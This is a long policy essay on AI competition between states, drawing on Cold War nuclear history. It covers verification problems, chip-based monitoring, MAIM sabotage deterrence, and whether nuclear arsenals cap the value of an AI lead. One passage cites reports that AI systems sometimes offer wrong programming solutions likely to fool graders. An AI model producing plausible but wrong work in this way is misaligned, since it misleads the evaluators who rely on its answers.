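Some powers are also easier to watch than others. Arnold thought in 2025 that China could track American progress more easily than the reverse, because at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier AI and even the biggest had poor security. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which faces far fewer limits on domestic surveillance than the American government does. But those companies increasingly publish their models, which anyone can examine. If Beijing saw American progress clearly while Washington had to guess at China's, the two governments could reach very different conclusions about who was ahead.

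Testing a rival's models directly seems a better approach, but a good result can overstate a model's ability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage reports that AI systems sometimes answer a programming problem with a wrong solution that people are likely to accept. An examiner who graded such answers carelessly would overrate the model.

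Brundage also expects AI to improve at different speeds in different kinds of work. An intelligence service can settle a disagreement about the number of missile silos in a field with better photographs. But if one country's models are better at programming and another's at planning, better measurement will not settle which country is ahead, because the answer depends on the task.

Outsiders can test only the models they can obtain, and a company may have a stronger one that it has not released. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs public. Their example is Anthropic's announcement in November 2024 that it had installed a Claude model in a Top Secret environment to help an American nuclear agency evaluate risks. Outsiders learned of the work but could not inspect it. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that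 a government could use visible commercial activity as cover for military projects.

Public statements are not much help either. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because he wanted to look strong. Arnold expects an AI power that fears sabotage to release false information that makes it look further behind than it is. Companies, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, have strong reasons to exaggerate what AI can do, because it attracts investment. A foreign government would therefore have to work out which motive lay behind each claim.

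### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a rival has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous breakthrough in any quarter. An intelligence service would detect 90 percent of such breakthroughs but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the quarters without one. These numbers are invented and probably generous to the intelligence service.

Over 1,000 quarters there would be 20 breakthroughs, and the service would detect 18 of them. It would also raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 quarters. Of the 67 alarms, 18 would be correct, or about 27 percent, so a government that attacked at every alarm would attack a harmless project nearly three times out of four.

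The same alarm is more credible to an official who already believes a breakthrough is likely. If the chance of one is 20 percent per quarter, the detector's alarms are correct about 82 percent of the time. Two advisers could therefore see the same evidence and disagree about whether to act, only because they started with different forecasts.

False alarms become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If a government has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm about each rival in a quarter when nobody has made a breakthrough, its chance of at least one is about 10 percent with two rivals and 19 percent with four. Three powers that all watch one another have six chances of a false alarm each quarter, and five powers have twenty. The chance of at least one false alarm among them is about 26 percent with three powers and 64 percent with five. These figures assume that the errors are independent.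 If every government misread the same unusual purchase of chips, false alarms would be less frequent, but several governments would be alarmed at the same time.

If the government acts only when a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the chance that an alarm is right rises to about 87 percent. But the share of real breakthroughs that it misses also rises, from 10 to 19 percent, and a fast-moving rival may not leave time for confirmation. The two sources may also not be independent. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. Customs records and satellite pictures of new data centres would both seem to confirm the mistake.

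### The dead zone for arms control

Even if rivals wanted to replace guesswork with inspections, the technology itself might prevent it. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When it is low, detecting cheating requires closer monitoring. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are likely to see many secrets beyond what they came to check.

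| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible if monitoring is not too intrusive |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and found that attempts at arms control failed for almost every one in the "dead zone", where governments need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but cannot accept them because they would reveal too much. For example, a net for clearing space debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites, and superpower efforts to limit anti-satellite weapons failed.

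In a later chapter on AI, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. Governments accepted inspections of nuclear power plants partly because an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft. To verify what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which could expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

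The theory assumes that everything else is equal, which is rarely true. Governments had other reasons to reject limits on drones and cyber weapons, such as expecting to be good at using them. A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved their missiles into hardened silos at remote sites to protect them, while space agencies kept launching large rockets above ground. These choices had nothing to do with arms control, but they made the silos distinctive enough for the 1972 agreements to be possible.

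Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make such choices deliberately for AI. They propose a cartel of the leading states and companies, which would let AI development continue but make military AI recognisable. Members might have to put a verifiable digital watermark in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and build them so that humans can follow how they reach decisions. Auditors would check compliance. Members would refuse to give military AI or security guarantees to allies that ignored the rules, much as nuclear exporters insist on safeguards.

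They think companies would join mainly for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could buy only from members. Companies also dislike being shut out of a market. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they stood to lose up to $600 million a year by staying outside it. And governments can provide services that no company could organise alone, such as the customs checks that 86 countries use to keep conflict diamonds off the market.

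The proposal addresses hidden weapons better than hidden capability. A watermark identifies a system as military, but a cheat could leave it off. Marking drones and missiles also would not reveal how close a company is to automating AI research. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brought small and short-lived advantages. If AI can produce a sudden and decisive lead, as some strategists fear, the incentive to cheat would be greatest where the cartel was most needed.

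### What outsiders can still count, and whether speed would help

Advanced AI chips are a more promising place to start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments could use them for verification. Each chip would carry a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove certain facts about what the chip had done, or prevent it from breaking agreed rules, ideally without revealing everything else the chip's owner was doing. That would ease the conflict between detection and secrecy that creates the dead zone.

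An international body would oversee production, keep a register of chips and data centres, and take some finished chips apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one chip in a thousand. If a cheat slipped n altered chips into the supply, and examiners recognised every altered chip they sampled, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 10 percent for 100 chips, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would probably expose a large secret cluster but miss a few altered chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need only one compromised device to smuggle a powerful model out of the system.

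Suspicious rivals would also have to trust the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own processor, and every chip would carry both and lock if they disagreed. This works best with two blocs. A third power would have to trust the other two not to conspire against it. China had similar reason to worry in the 1970s about what Washington and Moscow might agree.

Older chips without the processor would go unmonitored, but their share of total computing power would shrink as new chips were added. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip carried the processor, today's chips would make up about 30 percent of the total after one year and 9 percent after two. However, better algorithms would make the unmonitored chips more useful. Nobody has yet built such a system to the standard rival governments would demand, and Aarne and Petrie think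 existing commercial designs are probably not secure enough.

Sarah Kreps suggests in her chapter that faster progress might instead make rivals easier to understand. She argues that the greatest danger is in the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Until then, governments do not know what their rivals have or intend, and may assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through it quickly would leave less time for such mistakes. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to predict how a rival would react to a move, and perhaps reach similar forecasts.

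Kreps assumes moderate transparency, with governments able to follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and what companies disclose. She recognises this may be hard to achieve, because a government that reveals its progress could lose ground to one that does not, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. Faster releases can also reduce transparency. In the same collection, Miles Brundage reports that outside experts now often get days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

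The missile gap does not support her case for speed either. American fears about Soviet ICBMs subsided in 1961 because intelligence services found out how few there were. If the Soviet Union had built missiles faster but kept them hidden, Washington would have had more to fear without knowing any better how many there were.

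## Deterrence with a small force, and whether AI offers an equivalent

China used secrecy to protect an arsenal about a hundredth the size of either superpower's. If a weak state can deter a strong one this way, a country might fall behind in AI and still be secure. But this would be true only if some level of AI capability is enough to deter a more advanced rival, as a limited number of warheads arguably was.

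### Three standards of deterrence

Strategists disagree about how much damage a deterrent must threaten and how certain the retaliation must be. Assured destruction requires a great deal of both, while minimum deterrence requires much less damage. Bernard Brodie, an early nuclear strategist, argued in 1959 that a small country could deter the Soviet Union with a single thermonuclear bomb, provided the country was certain to be able to deliver it on Moscow.

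Deterrence through first-strike uncertainty doesn't require retaliation to be certain. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese political scientist and former missile engineer, asked how likely retaliation must be before an attacker's doubt is enough to deter it. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, once suggested that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans would need 95 percent to feel reassured.

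| Standard | Damage threatened | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Assured destruction | A large share of the enemy's people and industry | Close to certain |
| Minimum deterrence | One or a few cities | Certain for Brodie, merely possible for some others |
| First-strike uncertainty | Usually a few cities | High enough to make an attacker hesitate |

### Why more warheads stopped mattering

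In the early 1960s the US Air Force kept requesting more missiles and bombers, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, repeatedly asked his adviser William Kaufmann what the limit should be. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff answered with "some arbitrary assumptions". They assumed that the United States should still be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing a surprise attack. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes an earlier version that set the levels at 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

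The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office estimated how many warheads this would take. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* gives the office's figures for the first 100 warheads. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the office, published the whole series in 1971.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
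| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads would kill 37 million people. The last 400 would kill another 7 million and destroy almost no additional industry. A country has only so many large cities, so later warheads would fall on smaller towns or on ruins. McNamara gave somewhat different figures in his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, saying that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry. Such estimates were clearly rough, but the decline in damage from each additional warhead does not depend on the exact numbers.

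McNamara could not use the damage curve to decide how many missiles were enough. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would accept that number as large enough. McNamara could not have shown that he needed that many. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

Having enough weapons to deter an attack did not end the arms race. The Soviet Union kept adding warheads, and some American officials in the 1970s still sought superiority. But, importantly for the comparison with AI, Moscow could not remove the threat of retaliation merely by owning more warheads than Washington, as long as enough American weapons could survive a first strike.

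### The Soviet threat of 1969

China had exploded a hydrogen bomb by 1969 but had no good way to deliver one. Wu counts two H-6 bombers, which were slow and vulnerable to air defences, and a small number of DF-2 missiles. The missiles could reach only a few cities in the Soviet Far East, and crews had to launch them within hours of fuelling.

On 18 August 1969 a mid-level Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Later that month American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign of preparation for an attack. In September Victor Louis, a journalist who worked for the KGB, hinted in a London newspaper at a nuclear attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons and get rid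 of the Chinese threat for good.

Most of China's leaders left Beijing. On 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put the armed forces, including the missile troops, on alert. Wu knows of no other occasion when China put its nuclear forces on alert.

The attack never came, but China's bombs probably had little to do with that. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that the Soviets did not fear China's nuclear potential. According to Shevchenko, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told him in 1970 that a large nuclear strike would mean world war and a limited one endless guerrilla fighting. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* also credits China's strategy of "people's war", but it relies on Shevchenko's memoir too, so it adds little independent support.

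Shevchenko and Shlykov were both recalling past events and may have misremembered, but China's own statements fit their accounts. When Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport that September, he promised that China would resist a preventive war "to the end". He did not mention nuclear retaliation, although he had good reason to if he thought Moscow would believe the threat.

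A few bombs did not protect China from nuclear threats, and its size and population seem to have done more to prevent an attack. A country that is behind in AI may likewise get little protection from a token capability, while strengths unrelated to AI could matter a great deal.

### How China's small force became credible

Foreign opinion changed after China began deploying the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres, in May 1971. It was a mediocre weapon that took crews at least four hours to prepare and travelled with a convoy of service trucks, and China had only about 25 of them by the mid-1970s. In August 1971 Kissinger still thought the United States had some ability to disarm China, but by 1974 American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union.

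The arithmetic helps explain why so few missiles could matter. If an attacker strikes n weapons and each has a probability s of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each missile has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack (s = 0.1), the chance that at least one survives is 88 percent with 20 missiles and 93 percent with 25. To reduce that chance to Healey's 5 percent against 25 missiles, an attacker would have to cut each missile's chance of surviving to about one in 500.

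The formula assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others', which China's practices made doubtful. China kept most warheads away from the missiles in peacetime, and its missiles could launch only from sites that crews had surveyed in advance. An attacker who discovered the storage depots or the launch sites could have disabled many missiles at once. If an attacker had a 40 percent chance of discovering enough to disable the whole force, the chance that any missile survived could not exceed 60 percent, even with a thousand missiles.

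A surviving missile also has to work. In the mid-1970s very few Chinese missile regiments could launch without help from the defence industry or the test ranges. Foreign analysts could not see this, so they assumed deployed missiles were usable. Wu dates Chinese leaders' confidence in the force to about 1984, when it entered combat duty. For about ten years, China's enemies had more faith in its deterrent than Chinese leaders did. Wu thinks this gap helped keep the peace, because both sides had reason to be cautious. This is hard to generalise, since it depended on foreigners overestimating China's missiles.

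Wu later tested China's deterrent in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), using a simplified model in which China absorbs a nuclear first strike and tries to retaliate. He modeled a Soviet strike in 1984 and American strikes in 2000 and 2010, and found that retaliation was "far from assured" in these cases. China was especially vulnerable in 2000, before it had the DF-31, a solid-fuel missile that travels by road. Even in 2010, it could not count on landing a single warhead. In a 2019 talk on the model, *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu explained that China had put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival.

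China therefore did not have assured destruction during the period of the triangle. From about 1974, however, its rivals could not be sure that a first strike would destroy all its nuclear weapons, and they took that uncertainty seriously. Wu concludes that China needed very little to deter an attack. His model supports the claim that China's forces were vulnerable, but it cannot show that those forces were the reason nobody attacked. The Soviet Union still had to worry about a long land war, as it had in 1969.

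It is also unclear whether China was content with this arrangement. Wu thinks its leaders chose to live with uncertainty. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, argue that they wanted a force that could reliably retaliate, but that political and organisational problems hindered them. China has since moved well beyond a small force. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) estimates its stockpile at about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth fits Fravel and Medeiros's account a little better than Wu's, although American missile defences have also raised the number of warheads China might need.

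### Whether any level of AI is enough

Hundreds of warheads that reach their targets do terrible damage whether the victim has a thousand of its own or ten thousand. It's much less clear that a fixed level of AI would protect a country whose rival kept improving its own.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a lead in AI could compound until only relative position matters. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. They distinguish two levels of advantage that could follow. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation.

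A head start does not always grow, however. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is six months ahead:

- If ability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable.
- If progress slows, so that ability grows with the square of time, the leader is 2.25 times as capable when the follower has been going for a year, but only 1.21 times after five years.
- If progress feeds on itself and ability is inversely proportional to the time left before a runaway point, the leader is 1.5 times as capable a year before reaching that point and 7 times as capable a month before.

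If the gap between the United States and China stayed at a few months through years of rapid progress, it would be closer to the first pattern than the third. But the third might emerge if AI took over the whole research process, which it has not yet done.

If Mazarr is right that greater intelligence won't bring proportionate results, a growing lead in AI ability may not produce a growing lead in power. In much the same way, later nuclear warheads added less than earlier ones.

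This argument is stronger for some military tasks than for others. A military whose AI already schedules repairs well may gain little from a better one. In a contest between attack and defence, such as cyber operations, a system that was excellent last year may fail against this year's opponent. A country with more chips also has an advantage, because it can run more copies of an equally good model. There may therefore be a sufficient level of AI for particular jobs, but there is probably no general equivalent of McNamara's few hundred delivered warheads.

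### Deterrence by sabotage

A country with weaker AI might still be able to stop a stronger one from pulling away, because wrecking an AI project may be much easier than building one. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument of Hendrycks and colleagues has five main steps:

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all the others. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger.
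2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use such power peacefully, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project.
3. They would learn about the project in time to act.
4. They could disable it, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
5. A government that understood all this would expect sabotage and would not make an open bid for dominance.

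The third step faces the observation problems Arnold raised. Hendrycks and colleagues address the fourth by considering whether a country could protect its data centres by building them underground. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction. They conclude that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers.

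Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres or their power plants come next, though they think such attacks will probably be unnecessary. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI, are at the top. They want governments to discuss the ladder in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

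Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors. They think this would clearly justify disruption. They reject "AGI" as a red line because it is too vague, but they don't think every threshold must be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but Hendrycks and Khoja believe the ambiguous threat still deters rivals.

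Other parts of the plan come from nuclear arms control. Governments would agree not to fortify their largest AI projects, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. They would put data centres away from cities, keep advanced chips from rogue states and terrorists, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might do some of these inspections and report only whether a site complied. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and expect it to give governments a reason to develop better verification.

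MAIM partly resembles China's small force, because a project fails if even one saboteur succeeds. If three rivals each had a 40 percent chance of disabling it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6^3, or 78 percent. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, but a good defence against one rival may well stop the other two.

### What the critics object to

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government would lose its AI project whether it gave the project up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try to complete it.

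Suppose a government is deciding whether to pursue an AI project that rivals may sabotage. Let P be the probability that sabotage succeeds, V the value of winning, and C the government's losses from a failed attempt beyond the project itself. Trying is worthwhile if (1 − P)V > PC. When C is zero, any chance of success is enough. If P is 88 percent, trying is still worthwhile when V is more than about seven times C. An attacker facing an 88 percent chance of nuclear retaliation has far more to lose, because retaliation could destroy several of its cities.

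David Abecassis similarly objects that sabotage would not hurt a determined rival enough. Rehman and his colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that bad intelligence could cause conflict, but blame the race to superintelligence for that danger and think MAIM would reduce it.

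Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence because retaliation would be less reliable and a victim might not know who had attacked. They also question whether governments would have the foresight to threaten a rival's project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

MAIM's proponents argue that it does not need retaliation. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to disable a dangerous project before it is finished. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In their view, critics who ask for a reliable second strike or clear attribution are applying the wrong test.

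This reply is sound, but it makes the Cold War weaker evidence for MAIM. If MAIM rests on pre-emption, the relevant precedents are the preventive attacks that governments considered. Washington decided against attacking the Soviet Union in 1950 and did not attack China's nuclear programme before its first test. Moscow threatened China in 1969 and then held back. None of these three threatened or contemplated attacks stopped a nuclear programme, and China began deploying the DF-3 missile less than two years after the 1969 crisis. Governments might be more willing to order sabotage than a nuclear strike, but the long nuclear peace is poor evidence that they could do so safely.

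Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the claim that a determined government would try anyway. They argue that sabotage and the threat of it would slow the project, make the government spend money on protection, and encourage it to choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, others would know its intentions and could go further. This raises C in the calculation. The answer is reasonable, but most of the increase would have to come from the higher rungs of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

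### Riding out a rival's lead

As an alternative, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China renounce attacks on each other's AI programmes and prepare to withstand any that occur. It applies the logic of the second strike to AI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops a similar approach for the United States. "Riding out" is an old nuclear term for absorbing a first strike while keeping the ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however AI progressed. The strategy does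 not aim to win the race or slow it down.

A trained model is probably easier to preserve through an attack than a missile, because it is a file and a government can keep copies in many places. But the government also needs chips and electricity to run the model, and those are harder to hide. Even a model that survives may be of little use against a much better one. A 1970s missile could still destroy a city in the 1980s, whereas an AI system that survived an attack might be obsolete a year later. The United States would therefore have to keep improving its ability to counter new weapons, including ones that nobody has yet invented. If a rival's lead compounded quickly, the United States might be unable to withstand it.

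The two approaches also conflict on protecting data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry, while under MAIM a heavily fortified AI project could be a sign that its owner was preparing to seek dominance. If Washington followed their advice and Beijing believed in MAIM, American precautions could provoke the sabotage they were meant to withstand. Cold War negotiators could more easily distinguish hardened silos, which protected a country's ability to retaliate, from missile defences, which threatened its rival's. A fortified data centre could both protect its owner's ability to retaliate and threaten its rival's.

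Some forms of resilience avoid this problem. Backup systems for power grids, hospitals and banks would limit the damage from AI-enabled attacks without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. A rival would have little reason to see them as a bid for dominance, and countries without their own frontier AI could build them too.

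## Whether nuclear weapons still limit what an AI lead can achieve

Nuclear weapons could protect a country that falls behind in AI, however good its rival's AI becomes. James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, makes this case in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AI at any level, from today's models to superintelligence, is very unlikely to let a country safely conquer a rival that has a well-protected nuclear force.

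### Fearon's argument

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in thinking that nuclear weapons changed war because they can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. His argument about AI has five steps:

1. To escape this threat, a state needs either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.
2. Both are enormously complicated, and nobody can test them realistically.
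3. The threatened state has many ways to make them harder, even if it has no advanced AI.
4. The leading state therefore cannot be confident of escaping retaliation.
5. So it cannot safely invade a nuclear state, or force one to give up something vital.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. If this took 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the strike would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Spare missiles and backup sensors would improve the odds, but the attacker couldn't confirm its estimates without attacking.

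Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's and 2 percent the size of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons deter an invasion, and the United States, despite its much larger arsenal, has not been able to make it stop building them. Nuclear weapons have probably made North Korea safer, but it already had some protection. It had an alliance with China and artillery that could hit Seoul, and nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006.

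Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each government cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its military strength. Better AI would help a country win a conventional war, but it would not make the country more willing to risk its cities. This limit on an AI lead is only partly reassuring, because two governments that both cared intensely about Taiwan, for example, could keep raising the risk until a nuclear war began.

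Nuclear weapons also protect some things much better than others. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival considers marginal. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it dissolved in 1991, but they could not fix its failing economy or keep republics that wanted to leave. A country with a large AI lead might likewise take its rivals' markets and win over their allies without giving them a good reason to use a nuclear weapon.

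### Finding hidden weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make a disarming strike possible by creating a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and by locating every mobile missile launcher. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, a moving submarine slightly disturbs the temperature of the water and leaves a faint wake, and advanced AI might detect these traces in data from many sensors.

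Fearon's reply draws on a 2023 book about AI and nuclear war by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. Geist argues that the difficulty of sensor fusion (combining data from many sensors into one picture) limits what even a superintelligence could find. When information is incomplete and there are many objects to sort out, the calculation can become too large for any computer. Suppose three satellites each detect the same ten missile trucks, and an analyst must work out which detections belong to the same truck. There are (10!)² ways to match them, or about 13 trillion. With twenty trucks, there are about 6 × 10³⁶.

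The task is less hopeless than such numbers make it look, because a computer can often find a good match without checking every possibility, and an attacker with plenty of missiles could fire at several likely locations. Lack of information is a more serious obstacle, because no amount of computing can locate a submarine if no sensor has picked up a trace of it.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. According to a review in Insight Turkey, Geist shows that the hope of seeing everything dates back to American air defences in the 1950s, and that opponents have kept avoiding detection by moving and using complex terrain. His book also discusses "fog-of-war machines", AI systems built to deceive. The Modern War Institute suggests that they could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feed, or that swarms of underwater drones could imitate a submarine. Hendrycks and colleagues list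 these machines among possible superweapons because an attacker could use them to hide its intentions. Better deception could therefore make a nuclear force harder to destroy and an attack harder to see coming.

A threatened state may be unable to respond quickly enough. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, point out that America started building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. New missiles are often late. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that America's Sentinel missile is at least four years behind schedule and Russia's Sarmat more than eight.

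Some countermeasures are much faster. A government can send more submarines to sea, move its launchers more often or put out decoys. Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, also want the United States to prepare many different ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

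The attacker would also face delays if it needed new sensors or more accurate missiles. The threatened state would have the least time to react if AI made it possible to track its weapons with equipment the attacker already had.

### Command systems, missile defence and unforeseen weapons

An attacker might also try to block the order to retaliate. The Modern War Institute counts more than 250 separate systems in the American nuclear command network, which give a hacker many possible ways in. Fearon answers that a country can disconnect the most important parts from outside networks and use printed random codes that only the sender and receiver know. Any outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. These points are convincing for launch orders but less so for early warning, which depends on constant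 data from radars and satellites that an attacker could try to falsify.

Some ways of protecting the command network would create new dangers. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that can pass launch authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AI could therefore make an accidental nuclear war more likely without giving any state an effective first strike.

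Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder than a first strike because there are so many ways around it. Hypersonic missiles and bombs released from orbit can change course unpredictably. A government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia has been developing new delivery systems for years, partly because of American missile defences. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed distance of 14,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from being ready for use.

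Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns", superweapons that nobody has yet imagined. Fearon compares this kind of debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they play. He argues that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no countermeasure would be worth discussing, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI projects everywhere. He prefers to ask what it could not do. For instance, it could not predict a private coin toss, so a general who used one to choose a route of attack would remain unpredictable. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

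Generous and colleagues are less willing to set limits. They say that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover, and that a country can tolerate a huge number of failed attempts when each one takes little effort to check. As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that threatened American military superiority. The possibility of unforeseen weapons is a good reason to keep several unrelated ways of retaliating, but we can infer little from it about whether or when deterrence would fail.

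### Why the size of an arsenal matters again

Fearon's claim that an attacker needs either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence may also be too strict. A fairly good strike combined with a fairly good defence might be enough, because the defence would only have to stop the few missiles that survived the strike.

The table shows the chance that at least one weapon reaches its target. It uses the same formula as for China's early missiles, 1 − (1 − s)^n, but s is now each weapon's chance of both surviving the attack and getting through any defences.

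| Each weapon's chance of getting through | With 20 weapons | With 500 weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% |

Suppose there are no defences and better tracking cuts each weapon's independent chance of survival from 10 percent to 1 percent. For a country with 20 weapons, the chance of landing at least one would fall from 88 percent to 18 percent, turning a fairly credible deterrent into a very doubtful one. It would need about 210 weapons to get back to 88 percent. A country with 500 weapons would still have a 99 percent chance of landing at least one, although on average only five would get through instead of fifty.

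The bottom row adds a defence that stops nine out of ten of the surviving missiles. Even a country with 500 weapons then has only a 39 percent chance of retaliating. That chance might still deter an attacker who could lose a city and cannot test the numbers beforehand, but it is far below the near-certainty that Fearon expects to last.

McNamara's analysts found that warheads beyond the first few hundred added little damage, but they were counting only warheads that reached their targets. If very few weapons get through, a country may need a much larger arsenal to do the same damage. China could deter with few weapons in the 1970s partly because its enemies were not very good at finding them.

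More weapons still do not help if they all share a weakness, such as a single command network.

### How far China has moved from its Cold War position

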